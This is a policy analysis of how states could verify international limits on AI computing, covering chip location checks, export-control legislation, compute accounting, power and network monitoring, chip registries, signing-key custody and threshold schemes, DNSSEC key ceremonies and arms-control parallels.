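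This makes location one part of verification where a new partner might require fewer resources than the founders did. This advantage disappears if the founders collude, or if the newcomer suspects they might. In a larger group, the risk depends on how many landmarks a bloc of allies controls, and a host with eleven close allies among 22 members could dominate the network. Cloud companies raise a similar problem, since landmarks with different owners may all run on one company's machines. The memo recommends spreading landmarks across several providers and having them attest their own software. That attestation would depend on the chip vendors' signing keys, so it would help only states that already trust those vendors.

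### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's tracking tool

The practical push for location checks has come from American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to verify that their chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals.

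In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among these mechanisms, any one of which would satisfy the law. The bill could therefore take full effect without any chip responding to a landmark server. The committee's version gives the department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, rather than the original 180 days, and stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, which would let a smuggler move chips before the auditors came.

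Under a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch that disables the chip remotely or a geofence that stops it from working outside a permitted area. The Center says the bill forbids kill switches, but this clause would still let a manufacturer add one by choice. It does rule out making it compulsory to slow down or disable chips that fail a location check, an idea in both the IAPS survey and the memo. That would not hurt an agreement that only needs evidence.

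In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation. They also argued that many data centers are "air-gapped", with no connection to outside networks, and so could not answer a ping. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that such sites could use audits instead. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

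Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave a different account in November 2026. He said NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, but had never put this in writing. According to Newsroom America, NVIDIA did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this. Foster has an interest in the bill, and an unwritten remark would be weak evidence by itself.

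NVIDIA's conduct soon made his account more believable. On 30 November it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA had introduced the tool in 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips. The software is free and open source, and it already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement. The company will also keep sending people to customers' sites to check that chips have stayed there.

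The association's word "infeasible" now looks hard to defend for location checks on customers who want to keep buying chips, though the checks can still fairly be called "untested" on hosts who want to deceive. A cloud company in Malaysia that cheats risks losing its chip supplier, but a state that cheats on an AI agreement may have already decided that it can manage without a supplier.

The bill is close to passing. In July, congressional leaders moved to put it and two other export-control measures into the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the move, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures. They needed no further approval before going into the package, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales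 to China*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but the final text of this one had not appeared by 4 December, so the location requirements could still change.

None of these arrangements would serve both sides of an agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Fleet Intelligence records are used in audits by the US Commerce Department. Under the Chip Security Act, companies would report suspected diversions to the same department. The Act covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands within them, and NVIDIA's new requirement applies only to cloud companies outside the United States. A Chinese verifier would therefore learn nothing about the chips in American data centers. A pairwise arrangement would require the United States to open its own data centers to another state's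 landmarks, and that state to do the same for chips that NVIDIA did not make.

The House committee's version lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Rehman wants the record made compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. If the department agreed to share it, verifiers would have a starting list of chips in many host states.

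## Checking for computing that the reports leave out

A verifier can time a reply or check a signature only if a chip responds, and a chip that responds may also be doing other work. This leaves three gaps: unreported work on chips that do report, known chips that cannot attest, and undeclared chips. The verifier must close all three to account for all the computing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a host that intends to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice.

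### Unreported work on chips that report

An attestation report covers one deployment, meaning one copy of a program in one confidential virtual machine. The same computer can run a second virtual machine, and since each is sealed off from the other, neither can report what the other is doing. Gloria Z illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its reports account for all but 1% of their work. The missing 1% amounts to:

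10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations per second

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The missing 1% would reach that limit in 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Training rarely uses a chip's full speed, so a real run would take longer. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% of the computing would reach the limit in only 12 days. To keep the figure at 116 days there, a verifier would have to account for 99.9% of the work.

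Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure for this called compute accounting. The host keeps a register of every job and the chip-hours it used, and the verifier checks that the register is correct. The host then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. At the speed in the example, 10²⁴ operations take about 278,000 chip-hours, so the unexplained remainder must stay well below that.

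A verifier can check the register by rerunning some of the jobs. It picks entries at random, repeats the computation and compares the result and the amount of computing used with what the host declared. If one entry in 100 were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false entry 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the register held ten thousand entries or ten million. The verifier therefore doesn't have to rerun more jobs as a host grows. But the reruns need the host's models and data, which it will not hand to a rival, so they have to take place in a data center that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both parties can physically secure and that release only a brief verdict. A new partner would have to make sure it could trust the existing cluster or build another one with the host.

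Power meters offer a check that does not depend on the host's software, because every operation uses energy, but the amount varies a great deal. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on NVIDIA's A100 GPU to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter might fail to rule out. With little other information, the worst case was 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some kinds of operation run faster than the declared kind. In a practical test, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without exceeding the energy limit. The worst case fell to 5.9% only when they assumed, among other things, that the verifier could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, which no deployable method yet allows.

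Even 5.9% is too much for the example, because at that rate across the whole site, the hidden work would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days. The calculation covers a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend it to a facility.

A meter may be better at showing what kind of work is under way. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day. But the simulated site devoted nine-tenths of its AI power to one main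 job. The detector could reveal that a data center had switched from serving customers to training a model, but the test gives no reason to think it would detect training on 1% of the chips.

Sensors on individual chips might detect computing that the reports leave out. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of an NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current during permitted work. Software then flagged anything that did not resemble the recording. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. This is the most encouraging of the three results, although it comes from one chip running a small model.

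The recording makes it harder to add partners to an agreement, because it has to come from the operator's own hardware and inspectors therefore need access to each new host's machines. Kimpson found that if the recording omits some permitted work, the monitor raises constant false alarms, so the verifier at least knows that something is wrong. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, since the monitor can then miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. Somebody the verifier trusts would have to supervise the recording and probably return when the host introduced a new kind of work.

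Network measurements could add to this evidence, because chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else, enough to send out text but not to take part in a larger training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to install and monitor the equipment. It works better for high limits on total operations than for low ones. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 128 chips would reach the draft treaty's limit by themselves in 90 days, but would take almost 250 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations.

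Gloria Z also mentions random challenges. A verifier could send a chip a quick calculation that requires the declared model to be in the chip's fastest memory, and a chip holding something else could not finish in time.

Having the chips record their own computing is the remedy that would make adding partners cheapest. Existing chips already have counters that track their activity, but Gloria Z warns that these can leak secrets about the work. FlexHEG processors would combine signed records, which Petrie and colleagues call "receipts". The combined records could cover a whole site, and any number of partners could check the signatures. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop extra computation from slipping in with legitimate data. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled design and considers it difficult even in a single known data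 center.

Until such chips exist, most of the evidence about unreported work has to come from equipment that people install and calibrate at each host. A partner that joins later could use the same readings if it trusts whoever installed the equipment. Otherwise it has to send its own technicians.

### Known chips that cannot attest

NVIDIA's GPUs have supported attestation only since the H100, so a data center full of older A100s can be known to everyone and still send no reports. Baker and colleagues name Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore as other companies that have built or announced some version of confidential computing. Chinese chips could therefore support attestation too, but a newly announced feature doesn't help with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues also expect that a capable state could hack current versions. A verifier that accepts this view would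 have to treat many chips with working attestation like the A100s.

One solution is to add the missing hardware. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a FlexHEG-style processor and enclosure for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A technician would have to visit each chip, so the verifier would first need to know where the chips were.

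Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose a registry for this purpose. It would begin with a census based on chipmakers' records and any existing government lists, after which the owners would send some of the chips back for refitting. The registry would cover chips with and without FlexHEG and the data centers that house them, as well as the factories that make them. Inspectors would make random visits to each:

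| Registered item | What inspectors check |
|---|---|
| Chip with FlexHEG | The registered owner still controls it, and nobody has tampered with it |
| AI chip without FlexHEG | The registered owner still controls it, and it is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster |
| Data center | It contains no unregistered AI clusters |

Aarne and Petrie give three reasons for a registry. Inspectors need a list of chips to choose from at random. If a chip breaks the rules or stops reporting, the other members need to know whom to hold responsible. A record of chips without FlexHEG also helps inspectors notice if somebody is collecting them into a large cluster.

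The same arithmetic applies to random visits as to random reruns. If 1% of a host's registered chips had gone missing, a check of 300 random chips would find at least one missing chip 95% of the time. However, sampling reduces counting more than travel. If the host's chips were spread evenly over 40 sites, a random sample of 300 would almost certainly include some at every site. Inspectors could instead visit ten sites and count every chip there, but if all the missing chips came from one site, they would have only a one-in-four chance of choosing it.

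Security cameras could reduce the number of visits, as could chips that log when they have been switched off. Aarne and Petrie present cameras as a supplement to inspections. They do think that a registry could become unnecessary, but only under three conditions:

- FlexHEG devices are perfectly tamper-proof and permanently disable themselves if anyone interferes with them.
- The devices can always block a violation, so nobody needs the threat of punishment to deter one.
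- Nobody is worried about chips without FlexHEG.

They consider this very unlikely when states first start to rely on the technology. An agreement that only verifies cannot meet the second condition, because its hardware is designed to report what a chip does without stopping it. The third could not be met until the older chips were refitted or no longer useful. Any agreement that states could sign in the next few years would therefore include registries and visits, and each new host would add its own chips to the list.

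### Chips nobody declared

Random inspections of a registry cannot find a chip that was never on it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide this task into three sub-problems: "preventing escape" (keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules), "preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" (ensuring that newly made chips go to monitored facilities), and "detecting hidden capacity" (finding existing chips outside monitored facilities). The eight proposals for AI agreements that they compared focused mostly on preventing escape.

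They expect detection to fail first. New chips come from a few factories, which inspectors can watch, and the locations of monitored facilities are already known. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic than Gloria Z about controlling known data centers, but largely because they allow for shutting a facility down if monitoring leaves too much doubt. A shutdown would protect the agreement, but it would not help states that want to keep their data centers running while they verify what happens inside.

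Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on hidden capacity from the research group Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That search covered only large sites. Sales and ownership records connect 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not always to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

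Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Data centers that large need cooling equipment that looks out of place on buildings of their size. In one test, an image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Smaller data centers look much like other commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

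How much this matters depends on the limit that the agreement sets. The draft agreements they compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. With chips as fast as those in Gloria Z's example, a hidden cluster would need the following times to reach three of these limits:

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
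| 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷, any single site too small for satellites to find would need more than three years to break the agreement. With a limit of 10²⁴, a site a tenth of that size would need less than two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits to become stricter, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a dangerous model. Lowering the limit makes detection harder but doesn't make monitored chips any harder to monitor.

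These detection figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot fully rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal. They add that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips, are more cautious. They suggest that searching for secret data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

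Chip tracking has a poor record so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

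This weakens Aarne and Petrie's expectation that a census would reach very high coverage fairly easily, since a few multinational companies own most of the chips. That may be true of the world, where smuggled chips are only about 3% of the total, but it is much less true of China, whose participation matters more than almost any other state's. The Chinese government could declare the smuggled chips, but an American verifier would have no complete sales records to check the declaration against. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be hard to prove that no government has a secret data center.

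Part of the remaining evidence has to come from people. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each of these could reveal a violation in any of the three gaps. States have long experience with these methods and could start using them before any new hardware was ready. But their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

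### What each new host state still requires

Remote attestation and metering could do much of the routine monitoring, but people would still have to do most of the work of bringing in a new host state. Before the state joined, the other members would compare its declaration with sales records, satellite images and their own intelligence. Inspectors would then visit its data centers to count chips, install sensors and supervise the reference recordings, and later return for random checks and some repairs.

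The search for undeclared chips might be mostly a one-time job. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if members track every new chip, they need to look for hidden capacity only when a state joins, because no more chips can reach secret facilities afterward. Given the smuggling figures, tracking would have to become far more reliable before an intelligence agency could safely stop checking a partner, so cautious members would probably keep looking.

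The amount of new inspection work depends heavily on whether members accept each other's findings. If a state joins a full mesh of 22 members that don't share findings, each member has to inspect the newcomer and the newcomer has to inspect each member, which makes 44 new inspection programs. If they all accepted the results of one joint team, that team would only have to add one state to its rounds.

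Intelligence is harder to share than a chip count. An agency can tell others that a partner has no secret data center, but it will often refuse to explain how it knows. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying such findings. A large power can investigate with its own satellites and informants. A small state could buy commercial satellite images, but for anything they did not show, it would usually have to rely on what a larger partner told it.

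## Deciding who holds the signing keys

A signed report is worthless if the host or one of its allies can forge the signature. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept. Vendors such as AMD, Intel and NVIDIA put secret keys into their chips. Anyone who obtained one of these keys, or could certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports with any content, without needing a chip.

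### What each key lets its holder do

A partner that only reads reports needs no secret key, so it cannot change a report or affect the chip. Aarne and Petrie add that in a verification-only agreement, the chip's user always knows what it is proving and can refuse.

The holder of a root key can forge reports by certifying a device that does not exist. A supplier state could make its own forbidden cluster look compliant, or make a rival's compliant data center appear to run forbidden software. The rival could answer the false accusation by inviting inspectors. A forged report of compliance is more dangerous, because nobody would see a reason to inspect.

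Controlling the firmware gives even more power. A manufacturer normally signs its firmware, and the chip rejects firmware without that signature. Whoever holds the signing key could approve a version that misreports what the chip is doing, or one that refuses to run. If NVIDIA did this, checking hashes would not expose it, because NVIDIA also signs the list of accepted hashes and could add the altered version's hash.

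A vendor can also revoke a chip's certificate. The chip keeps computing, but verifiers reject its reports, so the host can no longer prove that it is keeping its promises.

Stopping the chip requires another mechanism. Petrie and colleagues describe an operating license, a signed permission with an expiry date that a chip needs to keep working. The issuer stops the chip by not renewing the license. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is the only reliable remote off switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. If any one of five governments can license the chip, it stops only when all five refuse, but if all five must sign, any one of them can stop it.

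States that only want to check each other can leave licenses out, which makes joining much less risky for a new host. But they would lose a way to deal with missing chips. If a host says that 500 chips disappeared in transit, its partners cannot tell whether that is true. Aarne and Petrie suggest that refusing to license those chips could restore confidence, but the partners would then need proof that nobody had secretly issued a license. Petrie and Aarne note a similar problem with firmware updates, where showing that a party has not signed something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the party's key.

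### Six possible holders

| Holder | Who could forge reports | Who could block updates or revoke chips | If a member leaves | What one more partner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The vendor, or someone who steals its keys | The vendor | No change, unless it is the vendor's home state | A copy of the root certificate |
| Supplier state, through the vendor | Its government | Its government | If the supplier state leaves, the others may lose updates and revocation data | The same copy, and confidence in that government |
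| Host state | The host, about its own chips | The host | Its partners lose its reports | Acceptance of the new host's key by every verifier |
| Each partner, with its own key | A partner, but only to those who trust its key | Each partner, for its own checks | The other partners' keys still work | A new key or certificate for every chip |
| Several states jointly | Any group that reaches the threshold | Any group large enough to keep the rest below the threshold | The others remove its key or replace the shares | Possibly a new share and a new threshold |
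| Shared body | Its staff, or a state that seizes its premises | The body, under its own rules | The leaver loses its vote | Membership |

The vendor holds the keys today, and in practice that also gives power to its government. NVIDIA could refuse a customer who asked it to forge a report, but it would find it harder to refuse a lawful order from the US government. Gloria Z thinks states would probably not accept a system that relies only on vendors based in one country.

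Giving the signing keys only to the host state would not be useful, because the host is the party under suspicion. But if a valid report needed both the vendor's signature and the host's, the supplier state could no longer invent evidence against the host by itself.

Giving each partner its own key best fits pairwise arrangements. A partner could watch the chip generate a pair of keys and then sign a certificate for the public one. Petrie and Aarne suggest an easier method, in which every party that monitors the factory publishes a table of the chips' public keys, and outsiders compare the tables. A newcomer that found the same entry in an American table and a Chinese one could trust it because those two governments are unlikely to collude, and would not have to handle the chip.

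A newcomer that trusted neither table would have to visit every chip already in use. At five minutes per chip, visiting all the chips at a site with 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, about four years of work for one technician.

Extra certificates also don't protect against a vendor that keeps copies of the secret keys it burns into its chips, because the vendor could sign false reports with the keys that everyone has certified. Outsiders cannot rule out that a vendor has kept copies. A physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret from tiny physical differences between chips, might help because the factory never has to write a secret into the chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker with the right probes might still read the secret while the circuit is using it.

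### A 3-of-5 threshold and a sixth state

Several states can control a key jointly by requiring signatures from any *k* of the *n* holders. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving FlexHEG firmware this way. The chip stores a list of authorized signers and their public keys. When an update arrives, the chip hashes it, ignores signatures from anyone not on the list, counts each signer only once, and accepts the update when it has *k* valid signatures.

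A threshold signature does the same job with one key divided into shares, usually by a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a 3-of-5 threshold, someone picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret key and gives each state a different point elsewhere on it. Any three states can work out the parabola from their points and recover the key. Two states learn nothing about the key, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at zero. Modern schemes let three states produce a signature without assembling the key in one place.

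With five states and a threshold of three, any three can approve an update or forge one. Blocking an update also takes three refusals (*n* − *k* + 1, for *n* states and a threshold of *k*). If two states are absent, the other three can still approve updates.

Admitting a sixth state looks easy, because the holders can give it another point on the same parabola and no chip has to change. But the threshold is then 3 of 6, and two groups with no member in common could approve conflicting updates. Among five states, any two groups of three share at least one member, who would know about both. Raising the threshold to four restores the overlap:

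| Threshold | Signatures to approve or forge | Refusals to block | Could separate groups approve conflicting updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | No |
| 3 of 6 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 | No |

Raising the threshold to four requires a new curve and new shares for every member. The members must also destroy their old shares, since any three states that secretly kept theirs could still sign. If each chip stores a list of signers instead, three of the original five can sign an update that adds the sixth and changes the threshold. Any chip that has not installed this update will still accept updates signed by three of the original five.

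The newcomer's alliances may matter more than any of this. Suppose two of the five members are close allies and the sixth state is a friend of both, so that the three act as a bloc. If the threshold is three signatures, the bloc can forge reports on its own. Raising the threshold to four prevents this but lets the bloc block every update, which the two allies could not do before the sixth state joined. The other three members have to choose which of these powers to give the bloc.

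A departure also takes some work. A state that leaves a 3-of-5 arrangement keeps its share, which is harmless only after at least three of the other four states have destroyed their old shares. If the chips use a list of signers instead, the departing state's signature remains valid on each chip until the others remove that state from the chip's list.

### FlexHEG's rules for changing the rules

Aarne and Petrie describe a detailed system of joint control for an agreement in which the chips enforce rules as well as report. In their basic design, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and the factory loads their public keys into each guarantee processor. New firmware, including any new rule, needs a signature from every approver. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months, and a chip that has not received a newer version by then locks down. If the approvers cannot agree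 on a new version, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

The consensus requirement prevents a coalition from writing rules against a rival, such as a rule that slows down a type of chip mainly used by one state. Expiry dates deal with a state that delays updating until everyone else has installed a stricter version, leaving it the only one able to break the new rule. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough when the chips only verify, because each report shows which version the chip is running.

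Extensions stop one approver from using everyone's chips as leverage, but they also create a loophole. If a single signature could extend the old firmware, an approver could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly keep the old firmware running in a hidden data center. Requiring signatures from a majority of approvers makes this harder. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign conflicting versions, though they leave the details to later research.

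More approvers make these rules harder to change. Suppose each approver independently accepts a proposed rule 95% of the time. The chance that all of them accept it is 86% with three approvers (0.95³), 77% with five, and 32% with 22. Governments often vote in blocs, so the real decline would probably be less steep. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a rule passes only if even the most risk-tolerant approver thinks it necessary, and a larger group is likely to include someone more tolerant of risk.

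Extensions by majority become more dependable as the group grows. With three approvers, two can block an extension or secretly grant one. With 22, it takes 11 to block an extension and 12 to grant one secretly. A large group would therefore rarely let the chips lock down, but it would also rarely change what the chips do.

That is a problem because software needs repairs. An approver that discovered a way around the rules could exploit it and refuse to sign the fix. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make rule-enforcing agreements unacceptable to many important states. If 22 states held vetoes, any of them could try this.

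The main alternative is a supermajority. If 15 of 22 votes were enough, seven objectors could not stop a repair, but they also could not stop a rule aimed at one of them. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to negotiate for enough votes to block a change.

A baseline ruleset would lower the stakes of losing a vote. A chip whose firmware expired would fall back to a limited set of permitted uses instead of locking down. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing small clusters with slow outside connections, and specific workloads that the authorities have permanently approved. An outvoted state could then keep running approved models, though Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major power would accept indefinite exclusion from frontier research. The baseline would also be hard to build into early devices, and a flaw in it might be permanent because owners could refuse the repair.

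The rules work best with few approvers. Aarne and Petrie would let smaller states act as one collective approver. Under that plan, 22 members might need only five approvers, and a small newcomer would join a bloc without any change to the chips. The bloc would need its own voting rules and someone to look after its key.

### The internet's root-key ceremonies

One signing key already serves users in almost every country. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates internet names into numerical addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures that expose forged answers. Trust in those signatures depends on a single root key, whose public half comes with software around the world.

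Before the system began, people argued about who should hold the secret half of the signing key. In *Securing The Root*, Kuerbis and Mueller (2007) proposed dividing the authority among several equal operators with separate keys. They wanted to dilute American control without having governments share power, and to let users turn to another operator if one had an outage. VeriSign, the American company that published the root's data, proposed sharing control among the operators of the root servers, according to the Internet Governance Project. The US government's NTIA asked for comments on six models in *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008), including one that divided the key among several operators.

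The system that started in 2010 has one operator, now an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names. The operator keeps the key in secure devices at two American facilities, one on each coast. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering.

The operator cannot follow its own procedures without outsiders. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), each device works only with credentials controlled by three of seven officers. Another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can restore it after a disaster. None of these people may have ties to the operator, ICANN or VeriSign. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, the 21 current holders come from 17 countries, including China, and three are American.

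Seventeen of the 21 positions have changed hands since 2010. A retiring holder passes on the credentials at a final ceremony, as IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains, and users' software does not have to change. Replacing the root key is much harder. Partway through one replacement, a study found that about 90% of resolvers, the servers that look up names, had accepted the new key, according to LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing*, an officer's account of a ceremony.

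Any number of new users can rely on the key by copying its public half, without anyone having to appoint another officer. This supports the idea that partners are easy to add, provided they do not ask for a share of control. But it depends on having a single trusted operator, and rival states may not be able to agree on one.

The officers also have less power than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. Each holds a key to a safe deposit box that contains the credentials, and IANA's policy requires everything needed to activate the devices to be inside the facility. The policy also includes the PIN for the smart cards, 11223344. American agents who broke in and opened the boxes would not need the officers' consent to activate the devices. The officers would be valuable mainly as witnesses who could tell the world that something was wrong, and some of them need an American visa to attend. A chip agreement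 between rivals would need facilities in more than one country, and probably a key that no single facility could use alone.

The DNSSEC officers are also volunteers from the technical community, whereas in a chip agreement governments would appoint the key holders and could order them to refuse to sign. DNSSEC has some protection against a missed ceremony because the operator can prepare signatures covering up to the next 180 days, each valid for at most 21 days. States could also sign FlexHEG extensions in advance, but a state that did so would give up its veto for that period.

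Misuse of the internet's key would also be easier to notice. The policy allows the key to sign little more than the root's own list of keys, which anyone can look up. A forged chip report might go to only one verifier. States could make misuse of a vendor's key easier to notice by publishing every device certificate, so that the vendor could not secretly certify an extra chip.

### Each new supplier brings another root key

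AI chips have several makers, each with its own root key, whereas the internet's domain name system has a single root to sign. DNSSEC's early adopters had a similar problem before anyone signed that root. They were "islands of trust", and NTIA noted that each had to manage its own keys and everyone else's.

Suppose *s* of *n* states have their own chip industries, with one root key each. Each root key needs acceptance from the other *n* − 1 states, which makes *s*(*n* − 1) decisions. With 23 states, that is 22 decisions if one state makes chips, 110 if five do, and 506 if all do.

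If the 23rd state uses only NVIDIA chips, the existing members' verifiers need no new root key. If it makes its own chips, all 22 existing members must examine another vendor's root key, firmware and revocation service before they can rely on its reports. Adding another American vendor would take more technical work, but it would not give another government the power to forge attestation reports.

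A joint authority could reduce the number of decisions by examining each vendor once and certifying its root key for everyone. The internet's engineers considered repositories where a trusted third party would collect and check keys for a group of users. *Hands-off DNS root zone security proposal* would have limited the central body to publishing its members' public keys, as an existing treaty organization does for electronic passports. A published collection saves each state from gathering the keys itself, but it does not show that the vendors are honest.

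A state with its own chip industry is both host and supplier. If China filled its data centers with Huawei chips, its government could order Huawei to certify false devices, so an American verifier would be relying on keys that the Chinese government could control. China would have the same problem with NVIDIA chips in American data centers. A third state that uses NVIDIA chips cannot order NVIDIA to forge anything, which makes its reports more credible to the United States. China could trust those reports only if the United States had no reason to help that state cheat.

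## Making the hardware acceptable to rival states

Even if states divide up the signing keys carefully, a chip with a hidden flaw could sign a false report with a genuine key. It could also leak data or shut down on a signal from abroad without its owner's consent. Rivals who want to use each other's reports therefore have to agree on the hardware as well as the keys.

Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Suppose a state declares that a sealed container holds a warhead, and inspectors from a rival state want to check this with a radiation detector. The inspectors need to know that the readings are true, and the host needs to know that the detector won't reveal how the warhead works. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the inspectors' task authentication and the host's task certification.

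Checking a detector is fairly simple if only the inspectors or only the host needs to do it. It is hard when both do, because each side wants to be the last to examine the detector in private. Tolk (2007) defines authentication partly as checking that nobody has modified the equipment, and inspectors can't be sure of that after the host has been alone with it. The host has the same concern after the inspectors have been alone with it.

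New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, gave the host a good deal of access to inspectors' equipment. Inspectors who wanted to use their own had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024). The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it with an inspector present, and kept it in a facility the host controlled between uses. Inspectors can protect such equipment with tamper-indicating seals and test it on calibration materials, two of the methods listed in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Even so, the 2024 paper calls authentication an open problem in arms control.

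MacArthur and colleagues propose a procedure that would let both sides finish their examinations. The two sides design the detector together and make several identical copies, and the host examines all of them. The inspectors then choose one copy at random for the inspection and take at least one more home to take apart. A host that had rigged one copy could not know whether the inspectors would use it, and a host that had rigged every copy would be giving the inspectors evidence of the tampering. Neither side may include a part that the other does not fully understand (a "black box").

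AI chips suit this procedure in one way, because a data center has thousands of identical copies to choose from. In other ways they are much harder to deal with. Rivals did not design them together, and almost no one except the vendor knows how they work inside. The host can lock away a radiation detector when the inspectors leave, but its AI industry depends on the chips running day and night, so a hidden function could do harm at any time.

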